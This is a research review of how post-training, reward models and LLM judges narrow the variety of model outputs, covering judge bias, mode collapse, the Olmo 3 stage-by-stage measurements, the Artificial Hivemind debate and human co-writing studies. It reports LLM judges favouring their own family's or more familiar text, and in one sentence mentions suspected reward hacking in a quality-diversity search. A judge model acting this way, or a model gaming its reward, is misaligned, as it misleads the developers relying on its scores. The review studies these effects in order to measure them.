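Even if reward models and judges don't prefer familiar text, they could concentrate a model on few answers just by giving different scores to answers that people like equally. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides relevant data in Infinity-Chat, a dataset of about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, 58% of which ask for creative content.

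For 50 of the prompts, the team gathered 25 human ratings, from 1 to 5, for each of 15 answers. They also gathered 25 human comparisons for each of 10 pairs of answers, for a total of 31,250 judgements. Many preference datasets have only about three labels per item, too few to tell an answer that everyone finds acceptable from one that half of the raters love and half dislike.

The team then compared the average human judgements with scores from six reward models and four judges (GPT-4o and Prometheus variants with different scoring instructions). The scores followed human judgements less closely when two answers were of similar quality. The table gives Spearman correlations, with the right-hand column covering the 60% of pairs that the most annotators had called similar in quality.

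| Scorer | All 500 pairs | 300 most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.404 | 0.205 |
| INF-ORM 70B reward model | 0.246 | 0.154 |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B reward model | 0.172 | 0.032 |
| GPT-4o, overall quality | 0.239 | 0.179 |
| GPT-4o, helpful, honest and harmless | 0.167 | 0.140 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that current reward models don't give equally good answers equal scores, so training overvalues one of them. They found a similar drop in correlation on answers the annotators disagreed about.

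Part of the drop is a statistical effect that would appear even if the scorers were no worse on these pairs. Suppose a judge's score equals the human average plus a random error, and the average and the error each have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the score and the human average is then 0.71. In a subset where the human averages vary only half as much, the correlation falls to 0.45 with errors of the same size. Answers that divide people also tend to have similar averages, so the same effect applies to them. With 300 pairs, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, so it is hard to say whether GPT-4o's correlation fell less than those of the reward models.

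The low correlations over all 500 pairs are harder to dismiss. A judge whose scores correlate with human preferences at 0.24 will often score two answers differently for reasons that readers don't share. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so training will push towards whichever answer the reward model overrates. If these errors are arbitrary, the favoured answer will be too, whereas a preference for familiar text would push different models towards the same kind of answer.

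Averaging human ratings can also remove unusual text even when the scorer makes no errors. Suppose half of the raters give a strange poem 5 and the other half give it 1, while everyone gives a pleasant, ordinary poem 3.5. The strange poem averages 3, so an accurate reward model would rank it second, even though half of the raters would choose it.

### Do judges favour their own kind of text?

Researchers usually measure how familiar a text is to a judge by its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. Less predictable text has a higher perplexity. If a model gives each token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2.

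*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) examined eight language models and found that GPT-4 in particular favoured its own answers. The models also rated text with low perplexity more highly than human raters did, whether or not the models had written it. The paper concludes that self-preference probably comes from a preference for familiar text, since a model's own writing is usually predictable to it.

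A strong model can seem biased towards its own answers simply because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this can distort a measurement of bias. Models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) both wrote and judged answers, but no model judged its own text. Each judge compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, with the answers in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements in total. A family's support is its average score, with a win counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

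Awuni and colleagues test whether judges favor their own model family by keeping the writer fixed and changing the judge. Simply checking whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports others would confuse bias with answer quality, since across the four families the two correlate at 0.95. That measure gives a large bias of 16 percentage points for Qwen, whose answers were the strongest in the study, and none for Yi, whose answers were the weakest.

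| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 |

All four judges favour answers from their own model family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points, with an average of 6.7. Yi's judge looked neutral because its preference for Yi's answers almost exactly offset their lower quality.

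Human raters also labeled some of the pairs without knowing which models had written the answers. Controlling for their labels hardly changed the estimated family effect. Only two raters' labels remained in the analysis, and those two raters agreed on 266 of 400 items, so the check could have missed smaller differences in quality.

Familiarity seems to explain much of judges' preference for text from their own model family. Judges typically gave each token a probability of about 0.50 in text from their own family and 0.25 in text from another (perplexities of 2 and 4). When Awuni and colleagues added this likelihood to a statistical model that already controlled for quality, style and length, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They say this result is descriptive and does not prove a cause. Models from one family may share training data and formatting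 habits that affect both the likelihood and the judge's choice.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), by contrast, found that self-preference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for text quality and each judge's severity. Labels naming an author did change the scores, however. In one comparison, texts that the judges had written averaged 5.16 when labeled as the judge's own and 4.60 when attributed to another model. The texts were identical under both labels, so familiarity can't explain the difference.

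Both effects could exist, since a judge could react to a label when it has one and to predictable wording when it doesn't. Awuni and colleagues' result is more relevant to a typical archive, where the judge sees a text without an author's name. But it is about model families rather than a judge's own writing, and its prompts cover many kinds of chat request, so the 6.7 points are not an estimate for fiction.

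Comparing one judge with others can hide a preference that they share. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference against three "gold" judges, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and finds that writing style and the judge's post-training data both influence the bias. But if the gold judges also give predictable text higher scores, the comparison does not measure that part of the bias.

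A panel of judges has the same weakness. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that combining judges reduces the variation between them but not their shared biases. Judges' ratings of model verbosity correlated with text length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. A panel with one judge from each family could largely cancel the preferences that Awuni and colleagues measured, because each judge favours a different writer, but it could not cancel a shared preference for stock phrases.

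### What the bias does to an archive

In a quality-diversity search, a judge's preference for familiar text affects which output wins each cell. Suppose two tragic horror stories about the lighthouse keeper compete, and readers would rate the conventional one 0.70 and the stranger one 0.75. If the judge adds 0.10 to the more familiar story, the conventional one wins by 0.80 to 0.75. If this happens in every cell, the archive contains the most conventional happy romance, the most conventional tragic romance and so on. Every cell is still filled, and the QD score is higher than it would be with the stranger stories.

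The bias can make an archive much more conventional while lowering its average quality only slightly. Suppose that quality and familiarity are independent and normally distributed among the candidates for one cell, and that the judge's score is quality plus half of familiarity, both measured in standard deviations. If 100 candidates compete, the winner's expected quality is 2.24 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for an unbiased judge. But its expected familiarity is 1.12 standard deviations above the mean, which is higher than that of about 87% of the candidates. With only ten candidates, it is higher than that of about 75%. A longer search therefore makes the winners both better and more conventional, and a test in which readers only rate the quality of each text would barely detect the bias.

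This calculation treats the candidates as independent. In a real search, the winners become examples in the prompts for later texts, so their stock phrases can spread to other cells. A preference for familiar wording could explain why the quality-only search in the QDAIF experiments drifted towards shared phrases, but so could copying from the same examples or the reward hacking the team suspected.

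A judge's preference for its own model family gives no candidate an advantage when one model writes them all. If several models contribute, or a person adds drafts, texts from the judge's family gain an advantage whenever they compete with others for a cell. The preference for low perplexity matters in both cases, because some of a single model's texts are more predictable than others.

When a search asks a judge to pick the better of two texts, their order can also affect the choice. In Awuni and colleagues' study, reversing the order changed the judges' choices in 55.4% of pairs, and Gemma's in 78.8%. Random guessing would change only half of the choices, so the judges must often have chosen by position. Showing the texts in a random order, as QD-Rec does, keeps either text from gaining a systematic advantage but still leaves many decisions to chance. Asking in both orders and counting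 a changed choice as a tie is more reliable. The search then needs a rule for ties. If that rule keeps the current occupant, it favours the texts that arrived first, which are likely to be the kind that the proposer writes most often.

A search could protect unusual text by using familiarity as a descriptor. It would compute each text's average log probability under a base model and divide the values into bins, so that texts compete only with others that are about as predictable. The least predictable bins would probably attract incoherent text as well as original text, so the search would need a minimum quality score for entry. Log probabilities could also be used to check the judge, even if they aren't used as a descriptor. The judge is probably selecting for familiarity if winners are consistently more predictable than the texts they replaced and readers in a blind comparison don't prefer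 the winners.

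## How much diversity does post-training remove, and at which stage?

Theory predicts that training a model to maximise a reward learned from preferences makes its outputs less varied. Experiments that compare models before and after each stage of post-training only partly support this prediction. In the most detailed of them, the finished models kept just over a third of the base model's semantic diversity, and most of the loss came during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences.

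### An early report and its correction

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a researcher who writes as Janus, compared OpenAI's base model davinci with its instruction-following model text-davinci-002. When Janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?", it repeatedly answered that there is no one answer to the question, and often gave the next token a probability above 99%. The base model's replies varied widely.

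Janus also prompted both models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely than the rest. The other model's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, and the probability of that answer ranged from about 10% to 70%, depending on the prompt. Its ranking of the numbers seemed unrelated to the base model's. Training therefore seems to have done more than sharpen existing preferences, at least if davinci resembles the model that OpenAI started from.

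Raising the temperature to 1.4 hardly changed the answers about bugs, and at 1.9 they broke down into nonsense before they moved away from the stock reply. Janus then rewrote parts of an answer by hand and let the model continue. Even after Janus added the claim that some people naively mistake shadows for substance, the model returned to the same conclusion, that individuals must decide for themselves whether bugs are real.

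Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title. After learning from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002, Janus changed the title and acknowledged the mistake publicly in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explains that OpenAI had instead used supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples. It also reports more collapse in this model than in models trained with RLHF, and some cases where RLHF models were less certain than base models.

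One of the best-known early examples of mode collapse came from supervised fine-tuning. Human preferences still played a part, because ratings determined which samples the model learned to imitate. If raters prefer familiar text, training on the top-rated samples passes that preference on, even without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

### Supervised fine-tuning against RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled comparison of fine-tuning and RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, then trained the result further with RLHF. For instruction following, they used existing models built from LLaMA 7B in a similar way. They sampled 16 outputs at temperature 1 for each of 500 inputs and measured how much the outputs differed in wording and meaning,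 and how much they contradicted each other.

RLHF substantially reduced the variety of outputs for a single input. It also reduced variety across different inputs, compared using one output from each of the 500, but the drop was smaller and appeared only on some of the measures. However, the RLHF models did better than the supervised ones, including on kinds of input absent from training, such as news articles instead of Reddit posts.

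This result fits the theory, because the KL penalty's strength was only 0.05. If the reward model's scores are on the usual scale, the optimal policy under a penalty that weak turns a 60/40 preference into near-certainty. But the comparison begins with the supervised model, so it doesn't measure how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed. How much each stage removes can also depend on the kind of diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured each step of a similar pipeline and found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the spread of next-token predictions and the variety of whole outputs differently.

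### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3 released the model at every stage of training, which let Karouzos and colleagues measure the base model and 12 post-trained versions of it, all with about 7 billion parameters. The versions belong to three lines:

- **Think** reasons step by step before it answers. Its supervised data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs followed, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.
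- **Instruct** answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but with supervised data from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
- **RL-Zero** went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Its six versions had rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mix.

The team gave every model 15 tasks, from school mathematics to stories and contested questions, and sampled 16 answers per prompt. For Think, they compared only the final answers, not the reasoning. The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity (mean pairwise distance between embeddings) each stage removed or restored, in percentage points. The last column averages the RL-Zero versions.

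| Task | Think: supervised | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: supervised | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | RL-Zero: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 93% |
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 | 100% |
| Contested questions | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 | 95% |
| News summaries (XSum) | −80 | −6 | +6 | −37 | −44 | 0 | 94% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 | 95% |

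On average, Think ended with 38% of the base model's diversity and Instruct with 34%. For stories, both kept 37%, and the effective number of different stories among 16 samples (the Vendi score) fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of that loss in both lines.

Instruct's training started from Think after supervised fine-tuning, rather than from the base model. Think had by then dropped to 38% of base diversity, and supervised fine-tuning on Instruct's data raised the figure to 62%. The 38-point loss in Instruct's first column is therefore the net result of a larger fall and a partial recovery, which shows that supervised fine-tuning can restore diversity as well as remove it.

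Karouzos and colleagues think the data explain the difference. In their view, a model that imitates two teachers becomes narrow because those teachers write in a limited range of ways, while Instruct's wider set of sources is less restrictive. They advise developers who value diversity to collect supervised data from many models. The advice is plausible, but no experiment varied only the number of teachers. The two datasets also differ in their kinds of task and in whether answers come with reasoning. The sources named for Instruct are also all OpenAI models.

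They explain the small effect of DPO on Think in a similar way. Think had little variety left to lose, and the preferred and rejected answers were already close together. The amount of variety left can't be the only reason, since DPO removed 37% of Instruct's remaining diversity but only about a tenth of Think's. The preference data may have contributed to the difference, because Instruct's developers added pairs judged by GPT models to the prompts that the two lines shared.

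### Does this contradict the theory?

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward to maximise, and a model that learned perfectly from varied answers would give varied answers too. Because Olmo 3's diversity drops sharply at this stage, the reward objective used later in training can't fully explain its narrowness.

Reinforcement learning or human feedback could still have caused the loss of diversity indirectly, because developers had used them to train the teacher models before those models wrote any data for Olmo 3. If that training narrowed the teachers' outputs, a model that imitated them would become narrower too, and the loss would appear at a stage that uses no reward. One could test this by fine-tuning copies of the same base model on equal numbers of answers from people, base models or preference-tuned models, and comparing the results. Kirk and colleagues trained their summarisation models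 on human summaries, and those models still had a good deal of variety before RLHF reduced it.

RL-Zero kept 93% of the diversity, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless to diversity, because training put little pressure on these models to change on most tasks. When GPT-4.1 mini compared their stories with the base model's, theirs won between 49% and 55% of the comparisons. Training had left the stories about as good and about as varied as before. Many of the RL-Zero versions had also barely improved on checkable tasks. On GSM8K, the base model solved 56% of problems at the first attempt, and the RL-Zero versions solved between 50% and 61%.

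These results don't show what happens when a model is trained to maximise a judge's reward for stories. The closest case is the RL-Zero version trained on a general mix of rewards and tested on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Its answers beat the base model's in 77% of comparisons, but its semantic diversity fell by about half, from 0.319 to 0.155. The Alpaca average across all six RL-Zero versions shows a smaller drop, because three of them kept nearly all their diversity.

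Better answers don't fully explain the drop, though. On Alpaca, the version trained on code and the version trained to follow checkable instructions both lost almost as much diversity, but they won only 55% and 33% of comparisons, respectively. The instruction-following version's answers therefore became both less varied and worse.

Instruct's results on GSM8K are clearer evidence that a verifiable reward can narrow a model's outputs. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 77% to 80%, but the diversity of its correct answers fell from 0.137 to 0.074. Since correct answers earn equal rewards, the possible causes are again that updates favour already likely answers and that some methods succeed more often than others.

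### Fewer errors or fewer good answers?

Part of the lost diversity may have been a variety of mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore compare the mean pairwise distance among all answers (D_all) with that among the correct ones (D_correct). The share of the loss that counts as real narrowing is

(D_correct of base − D_correct of tuned) / (D_all of base − D_all of tuned)

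The rest comes from removing wrong answers. On IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable requirements such as a minimum length, they report that 83.4% of the loss was real narrowing. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, they report 38%. Their own table of averages gives higher figures for both:

| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Think, all | Think, correct | Real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
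| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 95% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 70% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.089 | 0.064 | 65% |

The same calculation for Instruct gives 91%, 65% and 62%. Averaging the shares prompt by prompt could give different numbers. For MBPP, the paper may also have swapped the two parts, since 38% is exactly the share left for removed errors in Instruct. Either way, removing errors explains only a small part of the loss on IFEval. That task is probably the best guide to open-ended writing, because a text can meet a length requirement while saying almost anything.

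The method has a flaw that could affect all these figures. A problem counts towards the correct-answer average only if the model gets it right at least twice, so the base model's average leaves out many problems that a tuned model can handle. The two averages therefore cover different problems, and the base model's are probably easier. The flaw is worst for HumanEval, where the paper attributes less than 10% of the loss to real narrowing. The base model succeeded there in only 1.6% of attempts according to one of the paper's tables, and 18% according to another.

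The narrowing reduces the benefit of majority voting, which improves accuracy by taking the most common of several answers. With 16 attempts at each GSM8K problem, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's by less than half a point, to 93.4%. Think had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses models of equal accuracy. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning turned off both solved about 49% on the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and voting added 15 points to its score, compared with 7 points for Think.

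### Varied wording and missing reasoning

The models mostly lost diversity in meaning. Across the 15 tasks, average semantic diversity fell from 0.32 to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct, while lexical diversity held steady or rose on most of them. On contested questions, the lexical score rose from 0.24 to about 0.7 in both lines, while semantic diversity fell by 78%. Lexical scores may have risen partly because base models tend to repeat phrases within a single answer, which lowers their scores.

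The results on the contradiction measure are more mixed. On contested questions, Think's answers still contradicted one another on balance (1.04), while Instruct's did not (0.95). The contradictions in Think's answers may only reflect incoherence.

The team tested whether Think's outputs are so similar because it reasons before answering, which could lead every attempt to the same conclusion. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer at once. They report that this lowered accuracy, from 93% to 75% on GSM8K, and restored no diversity on any task. They conclude that the narrowness is in the model's weights and that users can't undo it when they run the model.

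For most tasks, the numbers support the claim that removing reasoning recovers no diversity, but summarisation is a clear exception. Without reasoning, the diversity of Think's summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also rose from 0.091 to 0.220 and from 0.092 to 0.167 on two sets of news articles. The summaries also got much worse. On Reddit posts, the share that the judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 13%. Much of the recovered diversity may therefore be variation among bad summaries, but the claim that none was recovered is too strong.

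All these results come from one family of 7-billion-parameter models, which the team sampled at a temperature of 0.6. The usual setting for the base model is 1.0, and switching to 0.6 lowered its semantic diversity by 11%, which is small next to the losses in the table. The team ran that check only on the base model, so a higher temperature might increase the tuned models' diversity by more.

### More variety among good outputs

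Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models can lose variety overall and still offer more good answers to choose from. They tested Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In code, preference tuning reduced variety in wording and in program structure, such as whether a program uses a loop or recursion, but not in what the programs did.

For stories, they used prompts from the same collection as the Olmo 3 study. Their story score multiplies the quality of both stories in a pair by the difference between them, so quality counts twice. Suppose a base model's stories have a quality of 0.5 and an average difference of 0.6, and a tuned model's have a quality of 0.9 and an average difference of 0.3. The tuned model scores higher (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 0.24) than the base model (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15), even though its stories are half as varied.

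The two studies are therefore compatible. Think's stories were 2.7 times less diverse than the base model's, so they would score higher on this kind of measure if their quality were more than about 1.6 times as high. That could well be true, since the judge preferred them to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. Which figure matters depends on the use. Someone who wants five decent story ideas is better off with the tuned model, while someone who can generate thousands of drafts and discard the bad ones may do better with the base model.

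Two things weaken the case for preference tuning, though. Both studies used GPT-4.1 mini to judge the stories, and a judge that scores familiar text higher would overstate the quality of the less diverse model. Shypula and colleagues' comparison also doesn't always isolate the training method. For Llama 2, the supervised and DPO models came from the Tülu project, but the reinforcement learning models were Meta's own chat models, which were trained on different data.

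### What a model says by default and what it can say

The Olmo 3 study measured what models write when they aren't asked for anything in particular, but a model that always writes happy romances by default might still write a tragic horror story on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes two problems, either of which can occur without the other. In default collapse, a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective. In steerability loss, the model gets worse at adopting another perspective even when explicitly prompted to.

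Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each side of a cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism. The questions cover six such differences. The team trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour each side, and tested them on questions held back from training, including all those about work and family. A question counted as steerable only if the model could follow instructions to take either side.

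With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all neutral questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability declined more gradually, and when it failed, the models picked the trained side even when the prompt asked for the other. The same happened with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. After equal amounts of training, the decline was greater when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weaker, which fits the theory's account of the penalty. The supervised results again show that a model can collapse without a reward.

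The effects also appeared in free-text answers, although all the training used multiple-choice questions. Steerability declined later in free text than in multiple choice. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in writing, until further training weakened that ability too.

To find out why steering failed, the team asked the models which of two answers matched a described perspective, without asking them to adopt it. On most of the questions where steering failed, the models could no longer identify the matching answer. Much less often, they could identify it but didn't give it. Further fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost steerability and left the default mostly unchanged, so a developer might be able to keep a preferred default without giving up the alternatives.

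This training was deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues say it isn't meant to represent the training of commercial models, which combines many aims. The experiment shows that strong training towards one view can damage a model's ability to express another, but it doesn't measure how much of this damage ordinary post-training causes. The Olmo 3 figures don't measure this either, because they come from prompts that didn't include a request for a different kind of answer.

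## Do different models converge on the same answers?

When each model narrows to a few answers, asking several models can recover some variety, but only if those answers differ between models. Jiang and colleagues claim that different models largely give the same answers, a pattern they call the Artificial Hivemind. A later reassessment disputes much of their evidence, but part of it holds up.

### Fifty answers from each model

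Jiang and colleagues tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from their Infinity-Chat dataset, drawing 50 answers to each request from every model. They describe 25 of the models in detail.

The average cosine similarity among a model's 50 answers to a prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while randomly paired answers to different prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some of the closest pairs of models came from different companies, including DeepSeek-V3 with a Qwen model (0.82) and with GPT-4o (0.81). Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching".

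The team can't say why models agree, because companies don't publish enough about their training, but it suggests shared data or training on text from other models. The second explanation fits Olmo 3, which was trained to reason using answers from two other companies' models. If many developers train on text from the same few models, their own models could come to favour the same answers.

The paper's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. The 25 models gave 1,250 answers. The team plotted them in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. The plot showed a large group of answers around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

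### Two clusters or one river?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, all chosen in advance. They also reanalysed answers that Jiang's team had shared from 43 of the original models.

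They first object that the plot hides most of the differences. In their own data, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variance, so answers that look close together on the plot may be far apart in the full embedding. Three clustering methods that used many more dimensions found 4 to 52 clusters per topic. On the original models' answers about time, the same methods found 4 to 44 clusters at their main settings.

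A cluster isn't necessarily a separate idea, though. A thousand river metaphors could form several clusters because some are short and others flowery. The counts also vary so much between methods that it's hard to take any one of them literally. The team therefore had a language model, Claude Fable 5, read each of the 750 answers about time and record what it compared time to. River appeared in 80.5% of answers, sculptor in 18.4%, pickpocket in 16.4% and weaver in 13.6%. These shares total more than 100% because 132 answers offered several metaphors. The model found 37 different comparisons, most of them rare.

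Many of the rare comparisons appeared only in the answers that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, 85.1% used river, and the effective number of metaphors was only 1.86. Answers from the original 43 models were even more concentrated, with 90.2% using river, 4.5% thief and 3.3% weaving.

So the description of two clusters was wrong, but the correction makes the models look less varied, at least on this prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that river is the dominant metaphor. They stress the rare alternatives because these show that models can produce other metaphors without retraining.

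The river count is also evidence, independent of embeddings, that the models agree. Each of the 15 models gave 50 answers, and 604 of the 750 mentioned a river, so at least 13 models used the metaphor, and the models can't each have had a different favourite.

Time was an unusually favourable example for the original claim. It was the least diverse of the 12 topics when the team compared answers from the same model, and the third least diverse when it pooled all the models. Across the 12 topics, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. Different models therefore seem to converge on the same ideas for other topics too, but much less strongly than for time.

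### What should a similarity of 0.8 be compared with?

The metaphors "Time is a river that carries us all" and "Time is a thief that empties our pockets" express different ideas, but an embedding model will place them fairly close together because they share a subject, a language, a form and roughly a length. Answers to unrelated requests share much less. Finding that models' answers to the same request are more similar than answers to unrelated requests therefore shows mainly that the models stayed on topic, which people would do too.

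For a better comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for pairs of the original models' answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas. They identified these pairs in two ways. For 15 prompts, Claude Fable 5 sorted 100 answers per prompt by core idea. For 50 prompts, a clustering algorithm grouped the answers, and the team compared answers from different groups.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
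|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (sorted by a model) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, same model (original paper) | – | 81% | 61% |

A similarity of 0.8 is more than three quarters of the way to identical answers if the starting point is 0.11, but only a third of the way if it is 0.70. With 0.70 as the starting point, the lowest similarity between models, 0.71, is about what one would expect from answers with different ideas, while the highest, 0.82, is still clearly above that level.

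The original paper's pairs exceed a similarity of 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some repetition remains after the stricter comparison. The size of this gap is uncertain, partly because the 61% comes from a test of min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and may count prompts by their average similarity rather than individual pairs. The figures for different ideas also depend on how finely someone sorts the answers. If "time is a river" and "time is a stream" count as different ideas, the comparison group includes near-duplicates and the gap looks too small.

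Another of the original measurements has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues pooled the answers from all 25 models to each prompt and picked the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight models. If every model wrote in its own distinct way, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Eight lies between these extremes, but nobody has measured the number for 25 varied writers.

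Neither paper compares the models with people answering the same prompts, which would be the most useful comparison. "Time is a river" is among the oldest human metaphors, so people might choose it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts online, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, so they discarded them. Research on essays suggests that people would be more varied. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added roughly two to eight times as much semantic diversity to a collection as GPT-4 essays did. That result covers only one model, so it doesn't show whether different models agree.

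Individual newer models still give repetitive answers. In the reassessment, the average similarity among answers from the same model was 0.805, about the same as in the original study. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish that the Artificial Hivemind exists, but they don't claim to have disproved it.

### How the original paper's wording changed

By October 2026, *Artificial Hivemind* was worded more cautiously than the passages quoted in the critique. The critique quotes it as saying that the time metaphors "form just two primary clusters". The newer caption describes "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection", although the main text still mentions two primary visual clusters. The newer text also states that the similarity between answers to different prompts is "not a matched baseline for same-prompt convergence".

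The recommendation has softened too. The critique quotes a call for "more generalizable solutions" in training and calls it unsupported, because the paper tested only one sampling method and no change to training. The newer text treats sampling methods as an important part of the solution and training as another, so some of the critique's objections apply less to the current paper than to the version it quotes. The criticism that the paper lacks a human comparison still applies, because the abstract still describes the effect as pronounced and links it to long-term risks.

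### Do people write more alike when they use a model?

Much of the concern about models giving the same answers is that those answers will spread into human work. Experiments on this question can include a comparison group of people who do the same task without a model, which the Hivemind study lacks.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story on an assigned topic. About a third worked alone, a third could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. A separate group of 600 people rated the stories. Novelty ratings were 5.4% higher for writers offered one idea, and 8.1% higher for those offered up to five, than for people who worked alone.

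The stories also became more alike. The team measured how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Offering writers one idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and offering five raised it by 0.72. Doshi and Hauser divided these increases by 8.10, the range of scores among people working alone, to get 10.7% and 8.9%. Some later papers report those percentages as the rise in similarity itself, but similarity rose by about 1%, from an average of about 90. The 1% figure understates the effect because the scores were all close together. Judging by the published standard error, one idea raised the average score by roughly half a standard deviation.

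Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, tested whether the kind of model matters. They hired 38 freelance writers to produce 300 short essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. The writers wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with the base model davinci, and a third with a version of InstructGPT, which was tuned on human feedback. When writers asked for help, the software offered five continuations, which they could accept, edit or reject.

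The writers used the two models about equally. They accepted a suggestion around 70% of the times they asked for one, and the models supplied about a third of the text. But only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. The team reduced each essay to its key points and measured how much the wording of those points overlapped between essays. The average overlap was 0.154 for writers working alone, 0.158 with the base model and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The text people typed themselves stayed as varied as before, so the loss of variety came mainly from the text InstructGPT added.

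This fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's outputs, but the two models may have differed in more than their tuning. The result is also less statistically certain than one might expect from 300 essays, because the same writers contributed repeatedly and each essay appeared in many comparisons.

### Replications and exceptions

*Epitome* (2025), which describes a platform for social experiments, includes a Chinese-language replication of the story experiment. The replication again found higher creativity and more similar stories, but it had only 31 writers in three groups.

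Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, suspected that the original writers produced similar stories because the ideas they were given all came from nearly the same prompt. When Wan and Kalman ran one of the original prompts 30 times, the ideas had an average similarity of 91 out of 100. They then had GPT-4o write 300 ideas as ten invented people, such as a comedy-loving technophile from the Caribbean. Ideas from different personas had an average similarity of 83.

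In the second part, 97 people wrote stories, either alone or with access to ideas from this pool. Similarity fell by 0.49 points with one idea and by 0.36 with up to five, but neither change was statistically significant. The experiment was small, but its margins of error exclude increases as large as those in the original experiment. Giving another group the uniform ideas would have made the result more convincing, because the comparison is between two separate experiments. The result suggests that the original stories were alike because the suggestions were similar, not because the writers had AI assistance. Ordinary users who all type a plain request would still get similar suggestions.

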